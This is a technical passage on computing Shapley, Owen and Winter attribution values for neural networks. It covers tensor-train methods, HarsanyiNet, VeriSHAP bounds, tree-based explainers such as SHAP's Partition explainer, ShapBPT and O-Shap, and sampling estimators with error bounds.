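Exact computation is hard for neural networks in general, but it may still be feasible for special kinds of network. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) studied binarized networks, in which every weight and every neuron's output is either $-1$ or $+1$. Engineers use these networks to save memory and energy. Each neuron in effect counts how many of its inputs have the same sign as their weights, and outputs $+1$ if the count reaches a threshold $R$.

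They asked which property of such a network makes its Shapley values hard to compute, using the marginal expectation.

| What stays small | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|
| Depth (number of layers) | Still hard, even with one hidden layer |
| Width (neurons per layer) | Polynomial, but the power grows with the width |
| Width and the thresholds $R$ | Polynomial, with a fixed power |

Limiting a network's depth doesn't make exact computation feasible, because a single wide layer can check all the clauses of a logical formula, with one neuron per clause.

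Limiting the width helps for a reason similar to why the table of votes works for a single neuron. An algorithm can go through the input features one by one and keep a running count for each neuron in the first layer. A count can stop once it reaches $R$, so for $W$ neurons there are roughly $R^W$ combinations of counts to track, however many features there are. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz make this precise with tensor trains, which are chains of small arrays, one per feature. Each array takes in the value of its feature and passes a limited amount of information to the next. The same chain also includes the deeper layers.

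The weights in the Shapley formula can also be written as a tensor train, because they depend only on how many features are present. So can the choice, for each feature, between its own value and one drawn from the data. The sum over $2^n$ coalitions then becomes a product of $n$ matrices. This product can be split among many processors, which reduces the running time to a power of the logarithm of $n$. The same holds for decision trees, sums of trees and linear models, because they can all be converted into tensor trains.

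Building the chain takes time proportional to $R^W$, multiplied by a polynomial in the depth and the number of features. With a threshold of $R = 5$, $R^W$ is 125 for a width of $W = 3$, about 10 million for a width of 10, and about $10^{35}$ for a width of 50. Layers in ordinary networks have hundreds or thousands of neurons, so the theorem is more useful for understanding what makes exact computation hard than for carrying it out on existing models.

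Marzouk, Bassan and Katz prove their results for Shapley values and leave other attribution rules to future work. Extending the results to Owen values looks possible, though nobody appears to have written out the proof. The weight of a coalition in Owen's formula depends only on how many other groups and how many members of $i$'s own group are present. If the features of each group are adjacent in the chain, the chain can carry these two counts as well.

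### A network that shows its own coefficients

Another approach is to design the network so that its coefficients $c_T$ are visible. If only a few of them are nonzero and we know which, the Shapley and Owen values take almost no time to compute. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) built such a network, *HarsanyiNet*, named after the economist John Harsanyi because game theorists call the coefficients $c_T$ Harsanyi dividends.

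Each unit in HarsanyiNet depends on a particular set of features, its receptive field, and works like a logical AND. It computes a weighted sum of some units in earlier layers, but outputs zero if any one of them is zero. Masking a single feature in its receptive field therefore switches it off, while masking features elsewhere has no effect on it. Seen as a game, a unit $u$ with receptive field $T_u$ is a multiple of the unanimity game $u_{T_u}$. The network's output is a weighted sum of all the units, so if $z_u$ is what unit $u$ adds to the output, then

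$$\phi_i = \sum_{u:\, i \in T_u} \frac{z_u}{|T_u|}$$

One run of the network yields all the $z_u$ and hence the exact Shapley values.

Chen, Lou and colleagues used three blocks of 100 neurons each for three tabular datasets with 8 to 12 features. The results differed from full enumeration by about $10^{-8}$ because of rounding. For images, they used ten blocks, each with 512 channels on a 16-by-16 grid. This network correctly classified 99.2% of MNIST digits and 89.3% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. The shallow ShapNet, an earlier design that also gives exact values, allows interactions among at most a few features and correctly classified only 40% of the digits and 20% of the photographs.

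The image results are less complete than the tabular ones. The features are positions in an internal map that the network computes from the image with an ordinary convolutional layer, not pixels. Full enumeration is impossible with so many positions, so the researchers checked exactness on 12 randomly chosen positions at a time and left the rest unmasked.

The hardness results don't apply to HarsanyiNet because it can't represent every function compactly. A network with $M$ units has at most $M$ nonzero coefficients for a given input. That is enough for some tasks, and Chen, Lou and colleagues report that most coefficients they measured in ordinary networks were close to zero. But a simple majority vote among 21 features has a nonzero coefficient for every set of 11 or more features, so HarsanyiNet would need over a million units to represent it. HarsanyiNet also can't explain a network that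 is already trained, so it has to be used as the model from the start.

Chen, Lou and colleagues compute only Shapley values, but here the step to Owen values takes one line. Each unit is a multiple of a unanimity game, so its contribution splits first between the groups it touches and then within each:

$$\mathrm{Ow}_i = \sum_{u:\, i \in T_u} \frac{z_u}{m_{T_u}\,|B(i) \cap T_u|}$$

The same run of the network would work for any partition, so an analyst could compare several groupings without running the network again.

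### Certified bounds for ordinary networks

Boetius and colleagues' algorithm, VeriSHAP, works on networks that weren't designed for it. It is based on ideas from neural network verification, the field of proving statements about a network's output for a range of inputs at once.

The basic tool is bound propagation, which starts with an interval for every input and computes, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each neuron's value. The bounds are always valid but often loose. In the small network, the inner part $x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ is the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so it can't exceed 1 if both lie between 0 and 1. Simple interval arithmetic gives a limit of 2, because it bounds the two occurrences of $x_1$ separately. VeriSHAP refines this method by also passing linear functions through the network. This gives tight bounds for linear models, and good ones wherever a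 network is close to linear.

VeriSHAP uses such bounds to handle many coalitions at once. It starts with all the coalitions that feature $i$ can join and computes a lower and an upper bound on the marginal contribution of $i$ across the whole set. If the bounds differ, it splits the set into coalitions with and without another feature, then computes new bounds for each part. Averaging the bounds with the right weights gives lower and upper bounds on the Shapley value.

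The weight of a part has a simple formula. If the part requires $r$ particular features to be present and $s - r$ others to be missing, its weight is

$$\frac{r!\,(s-r)!}{(s+1)!}$$

This is the probability that, in a random order, the $r$ features all come before $i$ and the others all come after it.

This example uses feature 1 of the small network, with the baseline at zero, and assumes that every bound is as tight as possible. Across all coalitions, feature 1 adds between 0 and 12, so its Shapley value lies between 0 and 12. We first split the coalitions by whether they contain feature 3. Feature 1 adds nothing to those without feature 3, so that half needs no further work. It adds between 0 and 12 to those with feature 3, which have a total weight of 1/2, so the Shapley value lies between 0 and 6. We then split this second half on feature 2. Feature 1 adds 12 to $\{3\}$, which has weight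 1/6, and 0 to $\{2,3\}$, so its Shapley value is exactly 2. The calculation handled the coalitions $\varnothing$ and $\{2\}$ in a single step, and such savings become large when there are many features.

Boetius and colleagues compared VeriSHAP with an optimized program that enumerates every coalition. The comparison used the marginal expectation with 100 background records and a single graphics processor. The table gives median times for some of their datasets. "Within 10%" means that the true value is guaranteed to differ from the midpoint of the bounds by at most 10% of the output being explained.

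| Dataset | Features | Enumeration | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Auto | 25 | failed | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | failed | 49 s | 322 s | failed |
| Sonar | 60 | failed | 13 s | failed | failed |

Enumeration is faster than VeriSHAP for up to 20 features, but then runs out of memory. VeriSHAP gives exact results for up to 25 features and can give useful bounds for 60. The number of features alone doesn't determine the time. On three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, VeriSHAP couldn't produce tight bounds. On a mushroom dataset, exact values took 25 seconds for a ReLU network but 670 seconds for a similar network that uses tanh, a smooth function whose curvature makes tight bounds harder to get.

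VeriSHAP's most striking example is an MNIST image of a 2, divided into an 8-by-8 grid of blocks. Each block was one player, and the baseline was zero. There are $2^{64}$ coalitions, more than $10^{19}$, yet VeriSHAP found the exact values in 34 seconds because the network's output was constant across huge numbers of them. This was only one image, and the score explained was for the class "4", so other images and scores may well take longer.

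Each block in this example is a group of about 12 pixels, and the game between the blocks is a quotient game. By the quotient property, each of the 64 numbers is also the exact sum of the Owen values of the pixels in its block. Splitting one of those sums among its pixels by enumeration would be infeasible, because it would require about $2^{74}$ coalitions for each pixel.

VeriSHAP's approach could in principle do this too, although Boetius and colleagues define it only for Shapley values. The bounds on marginal contributions would stay the same, and only the weights of the parts would change. Each weight would become the product of two fractions of the form above, one that counts groups and one that counts members of $i$'s own group. Nobody has reported trying this, so we don't know how long it would take for the pixels of a real image.

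## Groups within groups

With one layer of groups, exact computation is still exponential in the square root of the number of features. More layers can make it polynomial. Many inputs also have several natural layers. For example, pixels form patches, and patches form objects.

Eyal Winter extended the Owen value to groups nested within groups in *A Value for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation* (1989). *Share functions for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation* (Álvarez-Mozos, van den Brink and colleagues, 2013) gives the European Parliament as an example. Its delegates belong to national parties, the parties belong to parliamentary groups, and some of these groups have formal subgroups. A measure of one delegate's power should take all these layers into account.

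### Winter's value on a tree

The layers form a tree. Its root is the set of all features, the children of a group are the smaller groups inside it, and the leaves are single features. Winter's value is a feature's average marginal contribution over the orders that keep every group in the tree together. The Owen value is the special case with one layer of groups between the root and the leaves. Machine-learning papers often call both of them Owen values.

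Suppose the small network has a third temperature sensor, feature 4, that does the same job as features 1 and 2. With the three sensors in one flat group, each has an Owen value of 2, as before, and feature 3 has 6. If features 1 and 2 are instead put in a smaller group inside the sensor group, feature 3 still gets 6, but feature 4 now comes before both other sensors in half of the permitted orders, so it gets 3, while features 1 and 2 get 1.5 each. The three sensors are interchangeable, yet their values differ because of their positions in the tree. This happens with any three such sensors if every group has exactly two children, as in the most common software.

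To write the value as a sum, follow the path from the root down to feature $i$. At step $l$ the path enters one of $b_l$ sibling groups. Let $R_l$ be the set of the other siblings that are already present, and let $Q$ be the set of all features in $R_1, \dots, R_d$, where $d$ is the length of the path. Then

$$\mathrm{W}_i = \sum_{R_1} \cdots \sum_{R_d} \; \prod_{l=1}^{d} \frac{|R_l|!\,(b_l - |R_l| - 1)!}{b_l!} \;\big(v(Q \cup \{i\}) - v(Q)\big)$$

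Each fraction is a Shapley weight, as in Owen's double sum, which is the $d = 2$ case of this formula. The set $Q$ contains the features already present when feature $i$ is added.

The quotient property also holds at every level, so subdividing a group further never changes its total.

Besner (2020), in *Values for level structures with polynomial-time algorithms, relevant coalition functions*, expresses the value in terms of the coefficients $c_T$ of the unanimity games. The credit $c_T$ starts at the root of the tree, and at each node it splits equally among the children that contain a member of $T$. In the tree with the nested pair, if $T$ consists of features 1, 2 and 4, then feature 4 gets half the credit and features 1 and 2 get a quarter each.

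### A recursion for binary trees

If every group has exactly two children, all the Shapley weights are 1/2. The whole calculation then fits in a few lines:

```
explain(Q, T, w):
    if T is a single feature i:
        value[i] += w * (v(Q with i) - v(Q))
    else:
        L, R = the two children of T
        explain(Q,        L, w/2)    # sibling R absent
        explain(Q with R, L, w/2)    # sibling R present
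        explain(Q,        R, w/2)    # sibling L absent
        explain(Q with L, R, w/2)    # sibling L present

set every value[i] to 0
explain(empty set, all features, 1)
```

At every split, the recursion evaluates each child with its sibling absent and with it present, and halves the weight $w$ to average the two results. In the original three-feature network, the root splits into $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3\}$. The recursion then covers the same contexts as Owen's double sum, four for each sensor and two for feature 3, and returns the Owen values $(3,3,6)$.

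Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) derive this recursion in full in *ShapBPT* because they found no published derivation, although software already used it. They trace the idea to a brief sketch in Owen's 1977 paper.

### Counting the evaluations

In a balanced binary tree with 1,024 features, each feature is ten splits below the root. Each split doubles the number of contexts, so every feature has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ contexts.

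Many of the marginal contributions share values of $v$. Let $a(d)$ be the number of new evaluations for a tree of depth $d$. Splitting the root takes two, and each child then needs its own calculation in two contexts, so

$$a(d) = 4\,a(d-1) + 2, \qquad a(0) = 0, \qquad a(d) = \tfrac{2}{3}\,(4^d - 1)$$

(Rashid and colleagues print $4^{d-1}$ in the last formula, which is one level too few.) With $d = 10$, the correct formula gives 699,050 runs, plus two for the empty and full coalitions. At a million runs per second, computing all 1,024 values would take less than a second. The table compares this arrangement with others of the same features.

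| Arrangement of 1,024 features | Contexts per feature | Coalitions to evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced tree, two children per group | 1,024 | 699,052 |
| Balanced tree, four children per group | 32,768 | about 15 million |
| Flat partition, 32 groups of 32 | $2^{62}$ | about $3 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Chain, one feature split off at a time | up to $2^{1023}$ | $2^{1024}$, which is all of them |

The chain is also a binary tree, but its deepest features are 1,023 splits down. Computing its Winter values takes as many evaluations as computing Shapley values.

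Besner proves that the running time is polynomial if the number of children per group stays below a fixed limit and every group splits into at least two at the next level down. The second condition keeps the depth below about $\log_2 n$, and the chain violates it. The conditions limit the number of values of $v$ to compute, but not the time each one takes.

The earlier figure of 4,096 evaluations for 50 features, in a hierarchy of 2, 5 and 5 branches, is incorrect. Each feature has one sibling at the top level and four at each of the two lower levels, so each feature has $2^{1+4+4} = 512$ contexts. Covering all 50 features requires evaluating 9,724 different coalitions.

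### How the Partition explainer spends its budget

The SHAP software library includes a Partition explainer, which applies the binary recursion to any model. *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Fulop, 2024) reports that this explainer is the library's default for text and images. SHAP's documentation calls the results Owen values, but Fulop argues that they are Winter values for a binary tree, and SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* makes the same distinction. The tree comes from repeatedly halving a rectangle along its longer side for images, and from clustering correlated features for tables.

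A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features, and exact values would take about 1.7 billion evaluations. The explainer's default budget is 500. The code in SHAP's *_partition.py* spends it as follows:

1. Put one entry in a queue: the root, with an empty context and weight 1. An entry's credit is its weight times the change in output when its whole group joins its context.
2. Take the entry with the largest credit, ignoring the sign. Evaluate the model with each of the two children added to the context, and replace the entry with the four smaller entries of the recursion.
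3. Repeat until the budget runs out.
4. Share the credit of each remaining entry equally among the features in its group.

Splitting every entry on the first four levels takes 170 evaluations, and splitting every entry on the first five takes 682. The default budget is therefore enough for exact totals for 16 regions but not for 32. The explainer splits the largest entries first, so it gives finer detail where the output changes most and leaves other regions coarse.

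### What error stopping early leaves

The values always add up to the right total, because the credits of the four new entries sum to the credit of the entry they replace. The errors come from sharing credit equally in the last step.

The retrained network from before ignores sensor 2. With the baseline at zero, its exact Owen values on the tree are $(6, 0, 6)$. If the explainer stops after splitting the root, it divides the pair's 6 units equally and returns $(3, 3, 6)$, which gives sensor 2 a quarter of the credit even though it has no effect on the output.

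The order of splitting can also hide large effects. Consider

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 12\,x_1 - 12\,x_2$$

at the input $(1,1)$, with the baseline at zero. The exact values are $12$ and $-12$, but adding both features together doesn't change the output. If these two features form a small group in a large image, every entry for the group has zero credit. The explainer will split such entries last, and if it never gets to them it will report two zeros.

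There is therefore no general error guarantee based on the credits in the queue, but there is one when adding a feature never lowers the output. In that case, each feature's exact share of an unsplit entry lies between zero and the entry's whole credit, so the error in its value can't exceed the total credit of the unsplit entries that contain it. Most networks don't meet this condition, however. The argument also doesn't come from the SHAP library, and SHAP's code doesn't compute the bound.

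The explainer also has a faster setting that evaluates each child in only one context, either always without its sibling or always with it. This takes about two evaluations per feature, or 2,046 for 1,024 features. The interaction between siblings stays at the parent, and the last step shares it equally among all the features below. For the three-feature network, using only the contexts without siblings gives $(4,4,4)$ instead of $(3,3,6)$, even with no limit on evaluations.

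### ShapBPT: a tree built from the image

The Partition explainer halves rectangles without regard to what is in the picture, so an object that lies across the first cut ends up in both halves of the tree, and tracing its outline takes many more splits. Rashid and colleagues keep the explainer's approach but build the tree from the image.

Their method, ShapBPT, uses a binary partition tree, a structure that engineers originally developed for encoding images. It starts with every pixel as its own region and repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions with the smallest distance

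$$\text{(colour range)}^2 \times \text{area} \times \sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

where all three quantities refer to the merged region, and the squared range is summed over the colour channels. Regions of similar colour and compact shape merge first. The area term keeps the tree roughly balanced, which matters because of the cost of long chains. Once the tree is complete, the method works down from the root within a fixed budget. In the paper's text, the next region to split is the one with the largest attribution. The pseudo-code orders regions by weight alone, which would refine the whole image evenly.

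Rashid and colleagues ran seven experiments, most of them with 274 to 621 images. The models included image classifiers (a convolutional network and two transformers), an object detector, a network that recognizes facial attributes, and a system that finds defects in hazelnuts. They compared ShapBPT with SHAP's rectangles and LIME, each with budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 evaluations, and with several gradient-based methods. Two scores measured how adding or removing the highest-ranked pixels changed the output, and two measured how well those pixels matched the object's known outline.

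ShapBPT scored better than the rectangles on average across the experiments, and a budget of 100 was enough for it to beat most of the other methods. For the convolutional classifier, the rectangles did slightly better on one score, the rise in output as pixels are added. Rashid and colleagues present these scores and the run times only as plots.

The outline scores favour a tree that follows colour edges, and a classifier may rely on only part of an object or on its background. The experiment with an artificial linear model is more informative. The model outputs the fraction of the object's pixels that are present, so the correct attribution is known. A linear model's exact Owen values are the same for every tree, so any difference between ShapBPT and the rectangles comes from stopping early. ShapBPT did better at each of the three budgets. When Rashid and colleagues varied the budget from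 100 to 2,000 evaluations, the rectangles needed many more evaluations than ShapBPT to reach similar scores.

In a smaller test of the distance formula on 100 photographs, leaving out colour reduced the best overlap with the object's outline by 24%, and leaving out the perimeter reduced it by 4%.

Twenty graduate students also ranked four explanations for each of four images. They put ShapBPT first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM (a gradient-based heat map) in 33%, LIME in 10% and the rectangles in 6%. In pairwise tests, only the difference between ShapBPT and the rectangles was clearly significant. The students said they liked the crisp, low-noise maps, but their preference doesn't show whether the maps were faithful to the model.

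Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that their user study is small and that the amount of computation still grows exponentially with depth. They also couldn't use the masks from Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, because those masks overlap and don't form a tree.

### O-Shap: grouping by the model's own scores

Xiangyu Zhou, Chenhan Xiao and Yang Weng use the model itself to build the tree in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*. An edge detector first divides the image into small segments. For each segment $G$, the model then produces a score $f(G)$ from the image with everything outside $G$ masked. The algorithm repeatedly merges adjacent segments with similar scores until one segment covers the whole image, which typically takes four or five levels. It then applies the multi-level formula to the resulting tree.

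The merging is meant to ensure a consistency condition between levels, called the positive $\mathcal{T}$-property: if the model assigns a segment to a class, it must also assign every larger segment containing it to that class. For example, if the model classifies a segment showing a dog's face as a dog, it should classify any larger segment containing that one as a dog too. Zhou, Xiao and Weng show that rectangles can violate this condition and offer a proof that their own trees always satisfy it.

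The proof assumes that the score of a merged segment is the average of its parts' scores. Neural networks don't generally behave that way. For example, let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + 12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

with the input $(1,1)$ and masked features set to 0. Each feature alone scores 12, so the algorithm regards them as a perfect match and merges them. Together they score 0, and the condition fails. The stated merging rule is also incomplete. It minimizes the total difference in score between merged neighbours, which is lowest when nothing merges at all, so the result depends on a threshold that the paper leaves unspecified.

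O-Shap was tested on five image datasets, including brain scans, portraits and everyday photographs, and on one tabular census dataset. The main numerical comparison used the network ResNet50 and ImageNet-S50, a set of photographs with outlined objects from 50 categories. The table gives some of the results. Higher scores are better, and h-SHAP is an earlier hierarchical method.

| Measure | SHAP | h-SHAP | O-Shap |
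|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object's outline | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.338 |
| Energy-based pointing game | 0.566 | 0.478 | 0.569 |
| Match with the object's bounding box | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.471 |
| Seconds per image | 3.65 | 0.48 | 2.52 |

O-Shap clearly leads in overlap with the outline, but it is level with SHAP in the pointing game, which also measures whether attributions fall on the object. Its bounding-box score is the lowest of the three, and Zhou, Xiao and Weng acknowledge that it needs improvement. Their evidence that their segmentation is better than rectangles is mainly heat maps of six images. Another preprint, *Hierarchical Owen Value Explanations for Interpretable Brain Tumor Classification in Medical Imaging*, also reports better explanations and shorter run times with a hierarchy of image segments than with rectangles. Neither the ShapBPT team nor the O-Shap team tested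 the other's tree.

On the census data, O-Shap's attributions were correlated in much the same way as the features, and SHAP's were not. This is weak evidence that O-Shap is more accurate, because a model can use one of two correlated features and ignore the other.

The run times are hard to reconcile with the published algorithm, which loops over every pixel. If a tree has only five levels and 50,176 leaves, at least one pixel must have more than $2^{38}$ contexts, about 275 billion. No network can evaluate that many in 2.5 seconds, so the program must use an approximation that the paper doesn't describe. The SHAP baseline can't be exact either. Zhou, Xiao and Weng say its run time grows exponentially, but it rose only from 1.64 to 4.19 seconds as the number of pixels increased 64-fold. O-Shap's run time rose tenfold, from 0.32 to 3.19 seconds.

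### Do O-Shap's axioms single out the Owen value?

Zhou, Xiao and Weng argue that four axioms determine the Owen value: efficiency, linearity, group symmetry and group dummy. The last two are their replacements for Shapley's symmetry and null player axioms. In the terms used here, they require the following:

- Group symmetry: two features in the same group receive equal values if they add the same amount to every coalition inside that group that contains neither.
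- Group dummy: if adding a whole group never changes the output, whichever other whole groups are present, every feature in the group receives zero.

The four axioms don't uniquely determine the Owen value. When all the features are in one group, dividing the total equally also satisfies them. Equal division is efficient and linear, and it satisfies group symmetry because every feature gets the same amount. With only one group, group dummy applies when $v(N) = v(\varnothing)$, and every feature then gets zero, as required. In the three-feature network, equal division gives $(4,4,4)$, while the Owen value for a single group is the Shapley value, $(2,2,8)$.

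The Owen value doesn't even satisfy all four axioms. Group symmetry, as printed, compares features only when other groups are absent. In the retrained network, neither sensor changes the output while feature 3 is missing, so the axiom requires the two sensors to have equal values, but their Owen values are 6 and 0. The Owen value also violates group dummy for the function $12x_1 - 12x_2$, where the pair has no joint effect but its members' Owen values are $12$ and $-12$. Dividing the total among groups by the Shapley value, and then equally within each group, does satisfy all four axioms for every partition.

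The null player axiom doesn't deny credit to a redundant pixel that changes the output when its neighbours are missing, because such a pixel isn't a null player. Sensors 1 and 2 are redundant in this way, and their Shapley values are 2 each. Zhou, Xiao and Weng replaced the axiom because they thought it denied credit to redundant pixels. Owen's own five axioms avoid these problems by keeping the null player axiom for single features, testing symmetry within groups against all coalitions, and adding symmetry between groups.

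The printed formulas also contain a mistake in the weights. For a group of $g$ features, the weight of a coalition $S$ should be

$$\frac{1}{g}\binom{g-1}{|S|}^{-1} \qquad \text{but the paper prints} \qquad \frac{1}{g}\binom{g-1}{|S|}$$

With two features, the binomial coefficient is 1, so the mistake has no effect. With three features in one group, the printed weights give $(8, 8, 20)$ for the small network, which adds up to 36 instead of 12. The same mistake appears in the paper's Shapley and multi-level formulas, so it may be only in the text and not in the program.

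### Approximate Shapley values or a different quantity

With a larger budget, the results of Rashid and colleagues get closer to the Winter values of the chosen tree, which can be far from the Shapley values. In the earlier example with nine redundant sensors, a tree with all the sensors in one branch gives feature 3 a value of 6 instead of its Shapley value of 10.8, and more computation on that tree will not remove the difference. Rashid and colleagues nevertheless call their results an approximation of the Shapley values, and then simply "Shapley values".

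Owen and Shapley values agree if a model has no interactions among three or more features. Under either rule, a single feature gets all of its own coefficient $c_T$, and two features split their joint coefficient equally. The Owen split is equal because the tree separates the two features at exactly one node, where each gets half. When three or more features interact, the shape of the tree can matter a great deal. If the output is 12 when all 1,024 features are present and 0 otherwise, each feature has a Shapley value of about 0.012. A balanced binary tree gives the same values, but on the chain the feature that splits off first gets 6.

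Fulop found that tree-based values were close to exact Shapley values for 100 predictions of Californian house prices from eight features. Fulop compared them in a plot but didn't measure the error, and a test on one model with so few features can't show that the same holds for images.

The difference was useful in another of Fulop's tests, which repeated a known attack on a dataset about criminal defendants. The model in this attack bases its decisions on race but behaves harmlessly when an input looks artificial, as inputs with masked features often do. SHAP's Kernel explainer, which estimates ordinary Shapley values, credited several other features and so concealed the bias. The Partition explainer still showed the influence of race, although it also gave large values to some irrelevant features. Fulop suggests that keeping related features together makes the masked inputs more realistic,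 but warns that other attacks may still succeed.

One way to estimate Shapley values with trees is to take a tree of any shape and assign the features to its leaves at random. Averaged over all assignments, the Winter values treat every feature alike, so the average is the Shapley value, as it is for random flat partitions. One random tree therefore gives an unbiased estimate, though possibly a very noisy one. This doesn't apply to the trees in ShapBPT and O-Shap, which are built to keep related pixels together. Their exact values measure something different that depends on the tree, so heat maps of the same photograph from two different trees can differ even if both calculations are complete.

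## Estimating Owen values by sampling coalitions

A tree with few branches at each node makes exact computation fast, but the values then depend on the tree. With sampling, the analyst can keep the original partition, but the values are approximate. The Owen value is an average over many coalitions, so averaging over a random sample of them usually gives a close estimate.

### Drawing one coalition at a time

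To estimate the Owen value of feature $i$ in group $B_k$, repeat three steps $K$ times:

1. Shuffle the groups, and let $R$ be the set of groups that come before group $k$.
2. Shuffle the members of $B_k$, and let $S$ be the set of features that come before $i$.
3. Evaluate the model with and without feature $i$, and record the difference $X = v(Q(R) \cup S \cup \{i\}) - v(Q(R) \cup S)$.

The estimate is the average of the $K$ differences.

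The probability of drawing a particular $R$ and $S$ is the product of the two weights in Owen's double sum, so the expected value of $X$ is $\mathrm{Ow}_i$. The average of $K$ such differences has the same expected value, so the estimator is unbiased for every $K$.

In the small network with the groups $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3\}$, feature 1 adds 12 when the sampled coalition contains feature 3 but not feature 2, which happens in a quarter of the draws. Otherwise it adds nothing. Its contribution therefore has mean 3 and variance $144 \cdot \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac34 = 27$. Averaging $K$ independent draws divides the variance by $K$, so 1,000 draws give a standard error of $\sqrt{27/1000} \approx 0.16$.

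### How many samples are enough

A standard error describes the typical size of an error but doesn't limit it. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit that holds with a stated probability. If all the marginal contributions of feature $i$ lie in an interval of length $D$, then the estimate $\widehat{\mathrm{Ow}}_i$ satisfies

$$P\big(|\widehat{\mathrm{Ow}}_i - \mathrm{Ow}_i| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2K\varepsilon^2}{D^2}\right)$$

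Setting the right-hand side to at most $\alpha$ and solving for $K$ gives the sample size:

$$K \ge \frac{D^2 \ln(2/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For feature 1, $D = 12$, so the formula gives 1,063 samples for an error below 0.5 with 95% probability. The formula doesn't contain the number of features or groups, but the analyst has to know $D$. If the model outputs a probability, every contribution lies between $-1$ and $1$, so $D = 2$ is always safe.

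Mann and Shapley sampled orders to estimate Shapley values in voting games in 1960. Castro, Gómez and Tejada extended the method to arbitrary games in 2009. They chose the sample size with the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a normal distribution. In *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013), Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues object that the theorem holds only as the sample size goes to infinity, and that the error for a finite sample is unknown.

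Confidence intervals can be misleading when a feature contributes only rarely. If a feature adds 12 in one draw out of a thousand and nothing in the rest, its Owen value is 0.012. A sample of 500 draws has a 61% chance of missing the rare case. The estimated value and variance are then both zero, so the normal approximation gives a confidence interval of zero width at 0, which excludes the true value.

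Maleki and colleagues replace the approximation with two inequalities that hold for any sample size. Hoeffding's inequality requires knowing the range of the contributions, while Chebyshev's requires knowing their variance $\sigma^2$ and gives a sample size of $\sigma^2/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$. The table gives the sample sizes for feature 1 with $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

| Method | 95% probability | 99% probability | Valid for finite samples |
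|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 415 | 717 | Not guaranteed |
| Hoeffding | 1,063 | 1,526 | Yes |
| Chebyshev | 2,160 | 10,800 | Yes |

*Estimation of the Owen Value Based on Sampling* (Saavedra-Nieves, García-Jurado and Fiestras-Janeiro, 2018) adapts the sampling method to the Owen value. It also derives sample sizes that keep the absolute error within a chosen limit with a given probability.

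Estimating each feature separately takes two model runs per draw. Drawing one complete order that keeps each group's features together, and adding the features one by one, takes fewer runs. With a fixed baseline, $n + 1$ runs then give one marginal contribution for every feature. The contributions in each order sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, so the estimates satisfy efficiency exactly. Maleki and colleagues reuse orders in this way for Shapley values and note that the error bound for each player stays the same.

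If the limit has to hold for all $n$ features at once, $\alpha$ must be divided by $n$, which replaces $\ln(2/\alpha)$ with $\ln(2n/\alpha)$. For example, suppose an MNIST digit's 784 pixels are split into 28 groups of 28, and the network's output lies between 0 and 12, so that $D = 24$. Then about 12,000 orders, or 9.4 million runs of the network, keep all 784 errors below 0.5 with 95% probability. Exact computation would need about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ coalitions for each pixel.

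That comparison favors sampling because it allows an error of 0.5. If 784 pixels share 12 units, the average pixel gets only 0.015, so an error that large could hide almost every pixel's value. Lowering the limit to 0.005 multiplies the sample size required by Hoeffding's inequality by 10,000. The inequality assumes the worst case, and most pixels' contributions probably vary much less than it allows, but halving the error of a sampled average still takes four times as many samples. Sampling is therefore much better at finding a few large values than at ranking many small ones.

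### Spreading the samples over coalition sizes

A random shuffle is equally likely to put group $k$ in any of the $m$ positions, and equally likely to put feature $i$ in any of the $g$ positions within its group. The Owen value is therefore a plain average of averages:

$$\mathrm{Ow}_i = \frac{1}{m\,g} \sum_{a=0}^{m-1} \sum_{b=0}^{g-1} E_{ab}$$

where $E_{ab}$ is the average marginal contribution of $i$ to coalitions with exactly $a$ other groups and $b$ other members of its own group. Statisticians call each such set of coalitions a stratum. Stratified sampling fixes the number of draws from each stratum instead of leaving it to chance, which can remove the part of the variance that comes from differences between strata.

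For feature 1 in the small network, each of the four strata contains a single coalition, so one draw from each gives the exact Owen value, 3. With nine interchangeable sensors in a group, there are 18 strata. All coalitions in a stratum give the same contribution, so 18 draws, one from each stratum, give the exact value, $12/18 = 2/3$.

Maleki and colleagues proposed stratified sampling for Shapley values, and Saavedra-Nieves (2022) extended it to Owen and Banzhaf–Owen values in *On stratified sampling for estimating coalitional values*. The extended method takes either the same number of samples from every stratum (equal allocation) or more from strata that contain more coalitions (proportional allocation).

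The main test was a voting game based on the International Monetary Fund in 2002, when its 179 member countries formed 24 constituencies. A coalition wins if its share of the votes reaches a quota. The exact Owen values are available for comparison. Saavedra-Nieves used proportional allocation with 10 million draws per country and repeated the estimate for Austria 1,000 times.

| Quota | Average error for Austria | Largest error |
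|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00005 | 0.00023 |
| 70% | 0.00028 | 0.0014 |
| 85% | 0.00091 | 0.0061 |

With 10 million draws and contributions between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error at 0.00051 with 99% probability. Saavedra-Nieves states this bound for both kinds of allocation, but at a quota of 85% even the average error is well above it. Saavedra-Nieves notes this exception but does not explain it.

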